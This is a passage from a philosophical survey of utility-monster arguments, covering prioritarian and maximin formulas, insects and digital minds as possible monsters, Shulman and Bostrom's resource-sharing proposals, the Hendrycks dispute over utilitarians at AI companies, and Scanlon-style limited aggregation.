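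The argument fails because a monster can always benefit from more without needing an infinite amount. Barta accepts this about resources, allowing that a monster might require everything available. But the same is true of wellbeing. A finite stock of food gives a universal monster only a finite amount of wellbeing, and total wellbeing is still greatest when the monster eats all the food. Barta also understates the problem with para-optimal monsters. The wellbeing of the monster on the curve a·(1 − 1/x) also has an upper limit, yet the monster still takes most of the resource from its nine neighbours.

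### Prioritarianism and the priority monster

If the trouble is that the monster is already well off, prioritarianism looks like the obvious remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) follows the usual practice of treating it as a ranking of outcomes. In its simplest form, the value of an outcome is

f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ),

where w₁ is the first person's wellbeing, and so on. The function f always rises, but less and less steeply. (A utilitarian uses f(w) = w.) The slope of f shows how much a small benefit counts at each level.

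One example of a prioritarian formula is f(w) = −exp(−w/10). Suppose there are 1,000 units of a resource and everyone starts at zero. Each of nine ordinary people gains one point of wellbeing per unit, and a utility monster gains 1,000. A utilitarian would give the monster everything. Under the prioritarian formula, the best division gives the monster less than a fifth of one unit. It ends at about 180 points and the others at about 111 each, so it is only about 69 points ahead. The best division in Chappell's case also shares out the thousand units, leaving the monster at about −89 and the other nine at about −96.

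The same curve is extremely steep at the other end. A small benefit to someone at −100 counts about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as much as the same benefit to someone at zero. Suppose that nine people at zero again gain a point from each unit, while a tenth being, the monster, starts at −100 and gains only a hundredth of a point. There are 900 units, enough to raise each of the nine to 100. The formula gives all of them to the monster, which rises from −100 to −91 while the nine stay at zero.

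Pummer describes a "priority monster", someone so badly off that an arbitrarily small benefit to them would be better than an arbitrarily large one to the person who is currently worst off. We could create one just by extending a life of constant misery. He argues that all prioritarians have trouble avoiding this conclusion, however they weight benefits to the worse off.

His argument uses a long series of choices. Alfred is in intense pain every day, and Abby's life is just as painful but much longer. We can spare Alfred 365 days of pain, or spare Abby six minutes less than that. A prioritarian will surely help Abby. The next choice is between Abby and someone much worse off than she is, whose pain we could relieve for six minutes less than Abby's, and the series continues in the same way. After about 87,600 steps, the benefit has shrunk to half an hour. If each choice is better than the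 one before, it is better to spare the final sufferer half an hour of pain than to spare Alfred a year of it. Smaller steps can reduce the benefit further.

Utilitarians never take the first step, because they don't prefer a smaller benefit to a larger one. Pummer concludes that their view is more plausible in this one respect, but he says it has problems elsewhere. For example, if we can give a large benefit to either a badly off person or a very well off one, and the well off person would also get the pleasure of one lick of a lollipop, utilitarians have to choose the well off person.

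A prioritarian could limit how much extra weight anyone receives. In one version that Pummer considers, the weights range from 1 for the very well off to 8 for the very badly off. A tiny benefit then can't outweigh a huge one to someone who is also badly off. But the weights barely differ among people in a terrible state. If Alfred's well-being is −10, it would be better to spare him a 30-minute headache than to spare Abby 29.9 minutes of one, however much worse off she is. Pummer finds this arbitrary, since the case for helping Abby seems as strong as it was at the start of the series. This result still seems much easier to accept than the priority monster.

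The floor creates a worse problem. A being that always gets more than eight times as much wellbeing from a unit as anyone else would receive everything, however well off it became, so the theory would again face Nozick's monster. The prioritarian could avoid both monsters by keeping the ceiling, removing the floor and letting the weights fall quickly towards zero at high levels of wellbeing. A sufficiently efficient being in bottomless agony would still receive everything, which is the verdict Chappell defends.

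### The monster under maximin

Under maximin, the best outcome is the one whose worst-off person is best off. Nozick's happy monster is harmless under this rule, because it has no further claim once somebody else is worse off. But the rule is vulnerable to a being that is miserable and almost impossible to help.

If the being at −100 gained only a billionth of a point from each unit, the nine ordinary people would keep all 900 units under the prioritarian formula above. Maximin would still give every unit to the miserable being, raising its wellbeing by less than a millionth of a point. As Pummer observes, maximin ranks even the smallest benefit for the worst-off person above enormous benefits for any number of people who are only slightly better off.

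The American philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous. Barta reports that Nozick thought it was also vulnerable to monsters, namely badly off people who make unlimited demands on everyone else. Rawls's principle is less vulnerable than the version above because it defines the worst off by their share of social goods such as income. A being with more income than anyone else would not count as the worst off, however miserable it was.

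Views that give absolute priority to people below some threshold have a similar problem. Pummer points out that they imply a trivial benefit to one person just below the line is better than huge benefits to a million people just above it. Nojoumian (2024) notes in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians* that some prioritarian views have extreme aggregative implications and others extreme anti-aggregative ones.

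### Does every maximising theory have a monster?

Despite the many examples, it isn't possible to design a monster for every theory that maximises something. A theory has a monster if there could be a being and a stock of resources for which the theory's best division leaves everyone else with almost nothing. A rule that maximises the equality of resource shares has no monster, because it gives everybody the same amount, whatever they do with it. The claim that every theory has a monster is more interesting if it is limited to theories that look only at wellbeing and treat every increase in it as an improvement.

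Pummer describes a second series of choices that goes some way towards a proof. It begins with very large benefits for everyone, including Nozick's monster. At each step, everyone else's benefit shrinks slightly and the monster's grows by enough to compensate. At the end, the monster has an enormous benefit and nobody else has any. If every step is an improvement, the last outcome is better than the first. A theory that maximises a function can avoid this conclusion only if, at some step, no gain to the monster could outweigh the others' slight loss.

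Any theory that adds up f(w) across people faces a utility monster if f is continuous and has no upper limit or no lower limit. If K is larger than the value of one more unit to any ordinary person, we can describe a being whose wellbeing rises so that f increases by K with every unit it receives. If f has no upper limit, it can keep rising by K from any starting point, and if f has no lower limit, the being can start low enough to leave room for every increase. Each unit does more good with this being than with anyone else, so the being gets them all. Prioritarian theories of this kind cannot avoid the monster if lives can be arbitrarily bad, because a curve that gets steeper as wellbeing falls has no lower limit.

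A function bounded above and below is a counterexample to the general claim. An example is f(w) = w/(1 + |w|), which always lies between −1 and 1. Even lifting one being from the worst imaginable life to the best adds less than 2 to the total. Reducing a person's wellbeing from 1 to 0 subtracts one half, so no benefit to a single being could justify doing this to four people, though a large enough group of monsters could still justify it. However, a small relief to someone at −100 counts only about a ten-thousandth as much as the same benefit to someone at zero, so the theory gives very little weight to helping those who suffer most.

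*Rank-additive population axiology* (Pivato 2018) addresses a related question for theories that rank people by wellbeing, apply a function that may differ at each rank, and add up the results. Its "No utility monsters" condition requires that, for any number N, some outcome is better than every outcome in which N people exist at the same positive level of wellbeing, however high that level is. Pivato proves that such a theory meets the condition exactly when, for every N, the value of N equally happy people approaches a limit as their wellbeing keeps rising, and that limit is below the greatest value that any outcome could have or approach.

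In one of Pivato's examples, the best-off person can add at most 1 to the value of the world, the second best-off at most 2, and so on. Ten people can then never add more than 55, while eleven can come as close as we like to 66. So eleven sufficiently good lives are better than ten lives of any quality. Pivato acknowledges that using different functions at different ranks has a major problem, because comparisons between outcomes can then depend on people the choice doesn't affect.

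His condition is about how many people exist, and it restricts only how the theory values lives above zero. A theory can therefore meet the condition and still have a monster that starts in agony. For example, the function 1 − exp(−w/10) meets the condition, but it is the earlier prioritarian curve moved up by one, so it still gives all 900 units to the being at −100.

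## Animals, insects and digital minds as possible utility monsters

Nozick introduced the monster while discussing animals, and people who eat meat are the closest thing to a real example. *Humans Are Utility Monsters* argues that most people have always deferred to utility monsters, so philosophers who do the same should not be indignant about a theory that allows for such monsters. But a greater capacity for wellbeing would not by itself entitle humans to whatever they take from animals. A chicken killed for food may well lose more than the person who eats it gains from a slightly nicer meal.

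Other beings could outweigh humans in two ways. A single being might gain more from a resource than any human could, or a vast number of small beings might gain more in total. In the abstract of *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) suggest that insects might outweigh us in the aggregate, while AI systems might do so "either as individuals or in the aggregate". The difference matters because people may readily accept that billions of beings outweigh one, even if they find the reverse absurd.

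### Great numbers of small beings

The insect argument multiplies the number of insects by the probability that they are sentient (able to feel pleasure or pain) and by the intensity of their feelings compared with ours. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Issue And What To Do About It*, gives a worked version. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein. He starts with 600 billion insect deaths a second and assumes that each is only a 600,000th as bad as a painful human death, which he considers highly conservative:

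600,000,000,000 ÷ 600,000 = 1,000,000.

Insect deaths would then cause as much pain as a million painful human deaths every second, or about 31 trillion a year. At that rate, it would take 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours, to reach eight billion deaths, or one for every person in the world. Adelstein mistakenly says it would take about three weeks.

A divisor of 600,000 could come from giving insects a one per cent chance of being sentient and assuming that, if they are, their deaths hurt one six-thousandth as much as ours. About two people die each second, so the divisor would have to be about 300 billion for insect deaths to be only as bad in total as human deaths. *Insects Are Not Moderately Important* concludes that insect suffering is either the most important thing in the world or doesn't matter at all, since anything in between would be a strange coincidence. This is persuasive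 if importance is proportional to the sum of suffering. Someone who denies that tiny pains add up this way can take a more moderate view, as many people who work with insects do. *Caring about Bugs Isn't Weird* describes entomologists who kill insects for research but prefer to kill fewer of them and use less unpleasant methods.

People disagree most about sentience. Insects respond to anaesthetic, trade off pain against reward, and avoid places where they have been hurt. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Adelstein's post objects that any reinforcement learning system, a program trained by reward and penalty, can learn to avoid negative feedback. The commenter's example is trillions of copies of a chess engine that is bound to lose. This shows that such behaviour is weak evidence of suffering. But to bring Adelstein's total down to that of human deaths, we would have to lower the probability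 that insects feel anything by a further factor of 500,000, and it is hard to be that confident that they feel nothing.

The argument reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when Adelstein published a post called "Insects Matter More Than People". After the post drew much scorn, he added a note on 20 September saying that this was a minority view among utilitarians, analytic philosophers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). *On insect death and the crisis of post-literacy* (Beijer, 2026) attacks Adelstein for putting the odds that insects feel pain at over 50 per cent. Beijer points out that the experience of pain in mammals has a lot to do with the cerebral cortex, which insects don't have. That is a reason to lower the odds, but evidence about mammals can't rule out that a different nervous system also produces pain.

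The economist Noah Smith took the post more seriously. In *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, Smith (2026) says that comparing insects with people is useful because it exposes flaws in utilitarianism that AI will make harder to ignore. He credits the theory with supporting redistribution from billionaires to working-class people. But he also lists cases where it does badly, including the utility monster, and says that utilitarians don't care who gets to be happy and who has to be sad.

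However, caring more about distribution wouldn't necessarily favour humans over insects. On the prioritarian formula −exp(−w/10), a small benefit to an insect with almost no wellbeing would count about 148 times as much as the same benefit to a happy person with a wellbeing of 50. Smith's other complaint, that utilitarians have trouble when the population isn't fixed, is more relevant.

On Ponthiere's definition, whether insects are a utility monster depends on how much wellbeing they would get from a little more of the resource, so a large total of suffering isn't enough by itself. If nobody knows how to improve an insect's life, money spent on insects adds nothing to their wellbeing. Even if we do know how, a fixed number of ants can eat only so much, so their demand becomes insatiable only if we can keep creating more ants.

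In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) assumes classical utilitarianism and that animals with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for wellbeing. Suppose one person would have a million units of wellbeing, and the same resources could support two million ants with one unit each. The ants would have twice as much wellbeing in total, so a utilitarian choosing which population to create should choose the ants. The same reasoning could favour microbes or AI systems over ants.

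Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory, and he warns that self-interest and a poor feel for large numbers would make it seem implausible even if it were true. In practice, they might avoid some of its implications. We often don't know how to help insects, and humanity's fate will probably determine how many sentient beings exist in the distant future and how well they live. Utilitarians may therefore have reason to put people first for now, but only for as long as people are useful to everyone else.

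Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong question whether such moderation is consistent with the principles behind it. They review three recent books, including Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, and find that each suggests fairly conservative solutions while endorsing principles that could lead us to give human interests very low priority.

Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the difficulty. Sebo points out that anyone who recognises a duty to help others, or not to harm them, has to decide what to do when the needs of a few large animals conflict with those of many small ones. The numbers also matter for defenders of rights. *Ethics for a tragic world* (O'Brien, 2026) explains that if insects are sentient, and sentience is enough for a robust right not to be harmed, then much of what people do is seriously wrong. In *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, Adelstein likewise says he has arguments that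 don't assume the reader is a utilitarian.

### Minds that would gain more

The case for individuals with enormous capacities comes mainly from Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They think "utility monster" is pejorative and use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They distinguish this from a "super-patient", whose higher moral status would make its interests count for more than a human's, even if they were no stronger. They assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, and list nine ways in which digital minds could get more wellbeing from resources than humans do.

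| Route | What would give digital minds an advantage |
|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | People can copy software as fast as they can build hardware |
| Cost of living | Computing may become much cheaper than food and housing |
| Subjective speed | Faster hardware fits more experience into a calendar year |
| Hedonic skew | They could spend more of their time in pleasant states |
| Hedonic range | Their pleasures could be more intense than any human's |
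| Inexpensive preferences | Their desires could be very easy to satisfy |
| Preference strength | Their desires could be stronger than ours |
| Objective goods and flourishing | They could achieve more, know more and sustain deeper friendships |
| Mind scale | Minds much smaller or larger than ours may be more efficient |

Subjective speed is the trait that would make a digital mind most like Nozick's monster. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. A mind running a thousand times faster would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. At low speeds, doubling its hardware would nearly double its experience, so the returns would hardly diminish, whereas a human gains much less from a second dinner than from the first. Further increases in speed would become expensive near the limits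 of technology.

They argue that pleasures more intense than ours are possible, because evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing after a few moments in a fire, but no single meal can improve those chances nearly as much. An engineer could design a mind without that imbalance, with pleasures as good as the worst torments are bad.

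Digital minds could also become utility monsters through their preferences, which would take fewer resources but is more open to dispute. Someone could build a mind whose only wish is that there be at least fourteen stars, and satisfying it would take no resources. Some philosophers refuse to count unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could have ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement, which virtual reality could satisfy with few resources. Very strong preferences are harder to make sense of. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand changes none of its choices, so its choices alone can't show that it wants things more than we do. One could give every agent's preferences equal influence, but a thermostat might then count as much as a person.

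Whether a given amount of resources would produce more wellbeing in many small minds or a few giant ones depends on how wellbeing scales with the resources each mind uses. If a giant mind uses a thousand times the resources of a small one but has only a hundred times the wellbeing, many small minds are better. If it has ten thousand times the wellbeing, a few giant minds are better. Human-sized minds would be best only if this relation happened to change near our size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence.

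Mathers doubts several of these routes in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it and so miss the variety that some accounts of wellbeing require. Mathers also suspects that the most intense pleasure possible may be equally intense in every conscious mind. If so, digital minds could still experience pleasure more often and using fewer resources, but not more intensely.

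Mathers's main objection is that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individual and collective outweighing. Their definition concerns individuals, but the first route they list depends on how many digital minds there could be. Suppose eight trillion digital minds live alongside eight billion people, and everyone gets the same wellbeing from the same share of resources. Total wellbeing is greatest when everyone gets an equal share. The digital minds receive 99.9 per cent of the resources because there are so many of them, but none is more efficient than a human, and together they don't meet Ponthiere's definition of a collective monster either.

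Mathers is right about the definition, although copying can still affect efficiency. When more resources would do little for existing minds, whoever holds the resources can use them to create new minds, which benefit greatly from their first unit, so the group's returns need not diminish. This works only if creating a happy mind counts as producing a benefit. Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers deny this because they think morality is about making people happy rather than creating happy people. They answer that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. But as Mathers replies, one can deny that adding happy people is good without holding that an act is good only if it benefits some particular person.

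### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people about these possibilities in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought the subject important.

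Respondents were asked to suppose that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040, using machine learning. They then estimated how much of the total wellbeing of digital minds would, ten years later, belong to minds with more than 1,000 times the capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was 0 per cent, the median was 7.5 per cent and the mean was 23.1 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave large answers.

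Sceptics doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years or would have a commercial reason to. Some thought that wellbeing wouldn't grow in proportion to computing power, and others doubted that "1,000 times the capacity" means anything. Other respondents argued that digital minds have no obvious upper limit and could run very fast, and that utilitarians might build them on purpose. A few such minds could then account for almost all the wellbeing.

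These experts gave much more weight to the number of digital minds than to the capacity of each one. Their median forecast was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for wellbeing as a billion humans. The survey's question about super-beneficiaries was also about capacity, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define them by how efficiently they turn resources into wellbeing. The survey would therefore have counted a mind with 1,000 times our capacity even if it cost 10,000 times as much to run, but not a far more efficient mind with human capacity at a thousandth of the cost.

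### How much would be left for humans

Shulman and Bostrom argue that even people who reject utilitarianism would have to share resources with digital minds. If a government pays everyone a basic income and digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans, the money could quickly run out. A budget that pays $10,000 to each of eight billion people would pay only about $10 each if eight trillion digital minds also qualified. Dividing the budget according to who would benefit most could be worse for humans, because the money that keeps a person alive for a day might sustain a digital mind for a year. If they could vote, digital minds could also outvote humans.

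Mathers replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people think this is unfair, so a state could pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. This is a good answer to the argument for equal stipends, but a state would still run out of money if the number of claimants kept growing. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting reproduction, as we probably would if people could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes. Anyone who copied themselves might also have to share one vote with the copies.

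Shulman and Bostrom then compare three ways to divide resources. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives humans 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think that for humans, C might also be more than 90 per cent as good as A, because digital minds would make the economy much larger.

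Mathers finds this last figure unclear. The figure depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth diminishes. If human wellbeing grew with the square root of resources, 0.01 per cent of the resources would give humans only 1 per cent of the wellbeing they would have under A. On the curve 1 − 1/x, where x is a person's resources as a multiple of subsistence, C would give humans 90 per cent of their wellbeing under A if A offered about 100,000 times subsistence per person. On a logarithmic curve that starts from zero at subsistence, A would have to offer 10⁴⁰ times subsistence per person for C to reach the same percentage.

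The compromise is still attractive if wellbeing levels off at high incomes, but a maximiser has no principled reason to accept it. If B contained a trillion times as much wellbeing as all humans have today, the 0.01 per cent set aside under C could have produced 100 million times today's human total. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, if such beings already existed and everyone complied, simple utilitarianism would require us to give them everything and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. They recommend C because we may be wrong about morality, people hold different values, and compromise reduces conflict. Creating digital minds that want to uphold the compromise could make it last, although Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that engineering a mind's consent might be objectionable.

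### Giving priority to groups

Ordinary prioritarianism doesn't prevent digital minds from replacing humans. Suppose the resources that support one happy person could instead support ten digital minds, each with 100 times that person's wellbeing. Even though prioritarianism gives less weight to benefits for the better off, the ten digital lives would add more value than the one human life, and repeating the exchange would eventually replace every human.

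Group prioritarianism tries to avoid this by applying the prioritarian curve to the total wellbeing of each group. The value of an outcome is

g(W_h) + g(W_d),

where W_h is the total wellbeing of humans, W_d is that of digital minds, and g is the curve. If g is the square root and digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of all resources. At 10,000 times, humans get about 0.01 per cent, as in policy C. With a logarithm, humans get half, however efficient the digital minds are.

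The result therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. On the square-root version, a group a million times as efficient as humans leaves us with a millionth of the resources, so the utility monster problem largely remains. The logarithmic version protects us much better, but only if all digital minds belong to one group. If they formed 99 groups, humans would get 1 per cent. Supporters can reply that we mustn't invent groups at will and that outcomes containing different groups are incomparable. They then have to accept that creating a new group by oppressing some people wouldn't make the world worse.

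Group prioritarianism also gives strange results among humans. Suppose one group has a million members and another has 99 million, and everyone's wellbeing rises in direct proportion to their resources. Both the square-root and the logarithmic versions give half of the resources to each group, so members of the smaller group get 99 times as much each. Letting a group's size affect its claim solves this problem, but vast numbers of insects or digital minds can then crowd humans out again. The view protects humanity as a group, but not necessarily the people who would be badly off.

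### The dispute about utilitarians at AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that these ideas endanger humanity. He worries that many people who influence AI development lean towards total utilitarianism, which implies that happy AI systems could be worth more than humans. He compares policy C to keeping humans in a terrarium. He also argues that even utilitarians who want to keep some resources for humans might accept a risk of extinction if guaranteeing our survival meant giving up an enormous amount of future wellbeing.

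This follows from maximising the total, if AI systems can have wellbeing on that scale. The evidence about what people at AI companies would do is weaker. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. That is one person's estimate, and Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of the influential people he names endorse extinction. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, worries about a less direct route, in which utilitarians persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which becomes a pretext for neglecting human needs.

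Critics of Hendrycks reply that disliking a conclusion doesn't refute impartiality, since slave owners would also have disliked what impartial utilitarianism implied about slavery. The comparison is a good reason to distrust our judgement when our own privileges are at stake, but can't show that every unwelcome conclusion is true. Nozick's argument also relies on a judgement about a case, and moral philosophers can hardly do without such judgements. Hendrycks's argument would be stronger if he explained why belonging to the human species, or being connected to us, should matter in itself.

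Critics also point out that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control. AI systems might feel nothing, or they might suffer, and one with the wrong goals wouldn't try to maximise anyone's wellbeing. Someone who hopes for a universe full of happy AI therefore still has to work out how to give AI the right goals.

Hendrycks prefers eigenism, a theory that weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. It explains why parents may put their own children first. However, one critic reports that the paper setting out the theory gives a family dog about three quarters as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. Eigenism may not reliably favour humans over AI either. Shulman and Bostrom observe that we could have closer social ties to our AI advisers and assistants than to people on the other side of the world.

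## Many small harms against one large harm: limited aggregation

The argument about insects adds up an enormous number of very small harms until they outweigh something grave. The best-known example involving people comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In it, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits.

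Most people think we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching, but for a utilitarian the answer depends on the number of viewers. Suppose the extra hour reduces Jones's wellbeing by 10,000 units and the interruption reduces each viewer's by a hundredth of a unit. With a million viewers the two harms are equal, and with a billion, freeing Jones does a thousand times as much harm as leaving him there. If the interruption were more trivial, it would only take more viewers to outweigh the harm to Jones. The philosopher James Hart points out that pure aggregation, which always adds up everyone's gains and losses, would have the same consequence if the viewers suffered only fleeting itches.

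If we never added harms together and always helped whoever had the most at stake, we would save one person from death rather than a billion people from paralysis. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds this the least plausible option of all. Limited aggregation is the attempt to count the paralysed people without counting the football fans.

### When a weaker claim counts

Scanlon proposed that a lesser harm can still be serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one, in which case the number of people on each side matters; otherwise, we should prevent the greater harm. Frances Kamm had already defended a similar idea in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), calling it the "Principle of Irrelevant Utilities". In one of her cases, we can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Adding up the benefits favours the second option,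 but Kamm thinks a sore throat shouldn't determine who lives.

The most exact version comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, who calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five parts:

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two claims compete if we can't satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
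4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Aggregate Relevant Claims is still a maximising rule, but it leaves some claims out of the sum. Utilitarians and most prioritarians think that enough headaches, or enough cases of paraplegia, would outweigh a death. Under maximin, no number of either would. Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, enough cases of paraplegia would outweigh a death, but no number of headaches would.

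Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, explains "strong enough" by asking what a person could permissibly do on their own behalf. Suppose I am about to become paraplegic, a stranger is dying, and I have the resources to cure only one of us. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but I am allowed to save myself, so a claim against paraplegia is relevant to a claim against death. A headache is irrelevant because, even if I give my own interests as much extra weight as is permissible, I am not allowed to let the stranger die to avoid one.

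Halstead objects that Voorhoeve's test seems designed to produce the desired verdicts. Voorhoeve replies that judgements about cases are part of the evidence for any moral principle, and that the line between claims we can and can't sympathise with is important anyway. That seems a fair defence, but it isn't obvious why limits on what I may do for myself should also apply to a hospital manager with no personal stake. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) offers a different rationale, starting from what we could justify to each individual.

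### A cycle of three choices

The odd structure of limited aggregation is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least half as strong as the strongest claim competing with it. (This ratio is only an illustration, since Voorhoeve doesn't give one.) One person has a claim of 100, two people have claims of 60 each, and five have claims of 30 each. We can help only one of these groups.

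| Choice | Claims that count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One 100 or two 60s | All of them | Help the two, by 120 to 100 |
| Two 60s or five 30s | All of them | Help the five, by 150 to 120 |
| Five 30s or one 100 | Only the 100 | Help the one, by 100 to 0 |

We should therefore help the two rather than the one, the five rather than the two, and the one rather than the five. If all three groups are available, the strongest claim is 100, so the claims of 30 don't count and we should help the two. But if we then learn that we can't reach the person with the claim of 100, we should switch to the five, even though we were never going to help that person. Critics find this perplexing. It would even give us a reason to spend time finding out whether we could reach someone we wouldn't help either way.

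Voorhoeve replies with an example about promises. The government asks people to take in asylum seekers, and you have a spare room. You may refuse, because having a guest for months would disrupt your life. Then an old friend asks to stay, and you once promised to return a similar favour. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to take in an asylum seeker. If you must have a guest anyway, you might prefer to do the greater good. The friend's request therefore changes what you may do even though you turn the friend away, and you ought to check your email for it. This seems right, so it can't always be a mistake to let an option we won't take affect our choice.

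The cycle is a bigger problem for people who build the limit into their ranking of outcomes. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) imagines the driver of a runaway trolley with three buttons. One leads to a single death, another to a million broken legs, and the last to ten billion mild headaches. Doing nothing would cause all three. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then every button has a better alternative, and a consequentialist driver acts wrongly whichever they choose. Voorhoeve's rule avoids this by picking the middle option when all three are available, but it is a rule about whom to help. It is harder for a consequentialist to rank outcomes this way, because how good an outcome is doesn't seem to depend on which other outcomes were possible.

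Tomlin adds that even utilitarian choices can form a cycle. Suppose we must give a prize to A, B or C. Other people would be happiest if A won and least happy if C did, but C would be miserable about losing to A in particular. A utilitarian might then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The utilitarian can say that "choosing A and upsetting C" is a different option from "choosing A over B", but a limited aggregationist can likewise distinguish options by whose claims we neglect.

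Mann (2026), in *The Relevance View*, thinks choices among three or more options do reveal a flaw in Voorhoeve's version. Her remedy is a "binary contrastive" account of reasons, on which a claim gives us a reason to choose one option rather than a particular alternative. She also extends relevance to choices between future populations, where it limits the kind of adding up of possible people's wellbeing that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

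### From one death to millions of headaches

Norcross argues that consequentialists should accept that enough headaches can outweigh a life. He reasons that one person's mildly sprained ankle is worse than a headache but not worse than billions of people having headaches, so enough headaches outweigh a sprain. Likewise, enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle, and so on up to a severe mutilation, and enough mutilations outweigh a death. If "better than" is transitive (whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then one death is better than some number of headaches.

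The chain can be short. Suppose it starts with one person who has a claim of 100, and each step halves the strength of the claims and triples the number of people. The total rises by half each time, and every claim is just strong enough to be relevant to those in the step before. After fourteen steps, there are about 4.8 million people with claims of 0.006 each. Under the half-strength rule, we should prefer the larger group at every step, but we should help the one person if we compare the two ends directly.

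Norcross thinks it would be much less plausible to break the chain at some particular link. A break at the top would mean that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Limited aggregationists can accept every link but deny that the links settle how the two ends compare. They already accept cycles, so this answer is open to them, and the chain can then be used against them only if transitivity is more certain than the judgement about Jones. Norcross thinks it is, which is quite convincing for "better than" but less so for "ought to be helped rather than".

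Norcross also uses the example of speed limits, which *Types of Utilitarianism* gave to show that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives. Norcross examines eight differences between failing to impose this limit and killing someone to prevent headaches, and he rejects all of them.

It makes no moral difference that we can't identify the people whom fast driving kills. If a governor wanted to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York, dropping a hydrogen bomb so that nobody ever learned their names would be no better than rounding them up first. Not all the victims of fast driving chose the risk or benefit from it, either. Some are children, some are pedestrians, and others die from pollution without going near a car. It also doesn't help to say that the government only lets people die. Norcross imagines Fred,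 who is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for a town's headaches when he passes a drowning baby. Letting the baby drown seems about as bad as killing someone to cure the headaches.

A better reply is that the drivers' claims may be larger than they look. Someone who drives 6,000 highway miles a year would spend 20 more hours on the road each year at 50 miles per hour than at 60, or 1,000 hours over fifty years. Scanlon and others think that a lifetime of untreated minor ailments might be relevant to a death even though one ailment isn't, and the same could be true of delays. Many people would say that I needn't give up 1,000 hours to save a stranger. If so, the delays pass Voorhoeve's test. But the reply only works if we judge the whole policy at once. Keeping the higher limit for a single day would save each driver a few minutes, and it might still lead to deaths.

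### Small risks of death

Another of Norcross's arguments, in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), uses risk directly. It starts from two claims that he thinks most people accept. The first is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. The second is that it is better for them to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. If both are true and "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million such headaches.

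One response is that a one-in-a-million risk of death gives a person only a tiny claim, and that five million such claims can't outweigh the claim of one person who is certain to die. Michael Otsuka defends a view of this kind. But if the risks are independent, we should expect about five of the five million to die, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 per cent. It is hard to see why saving one identified person should take priority over saving about five unidentified people.

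Alternatively, we could look at the harms that would actually result. Five people will probably die, and headaches are too minor to count against a death, so the five million should put up with their headaches. But this approach would stop them from taking a risk that each may reasonably want to take. Philosophers call the approach based on people's prospects "ex ante" and the one based on final harms "ex post". Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that the most popular versions of both are mistaken.

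### Adding people to both sides

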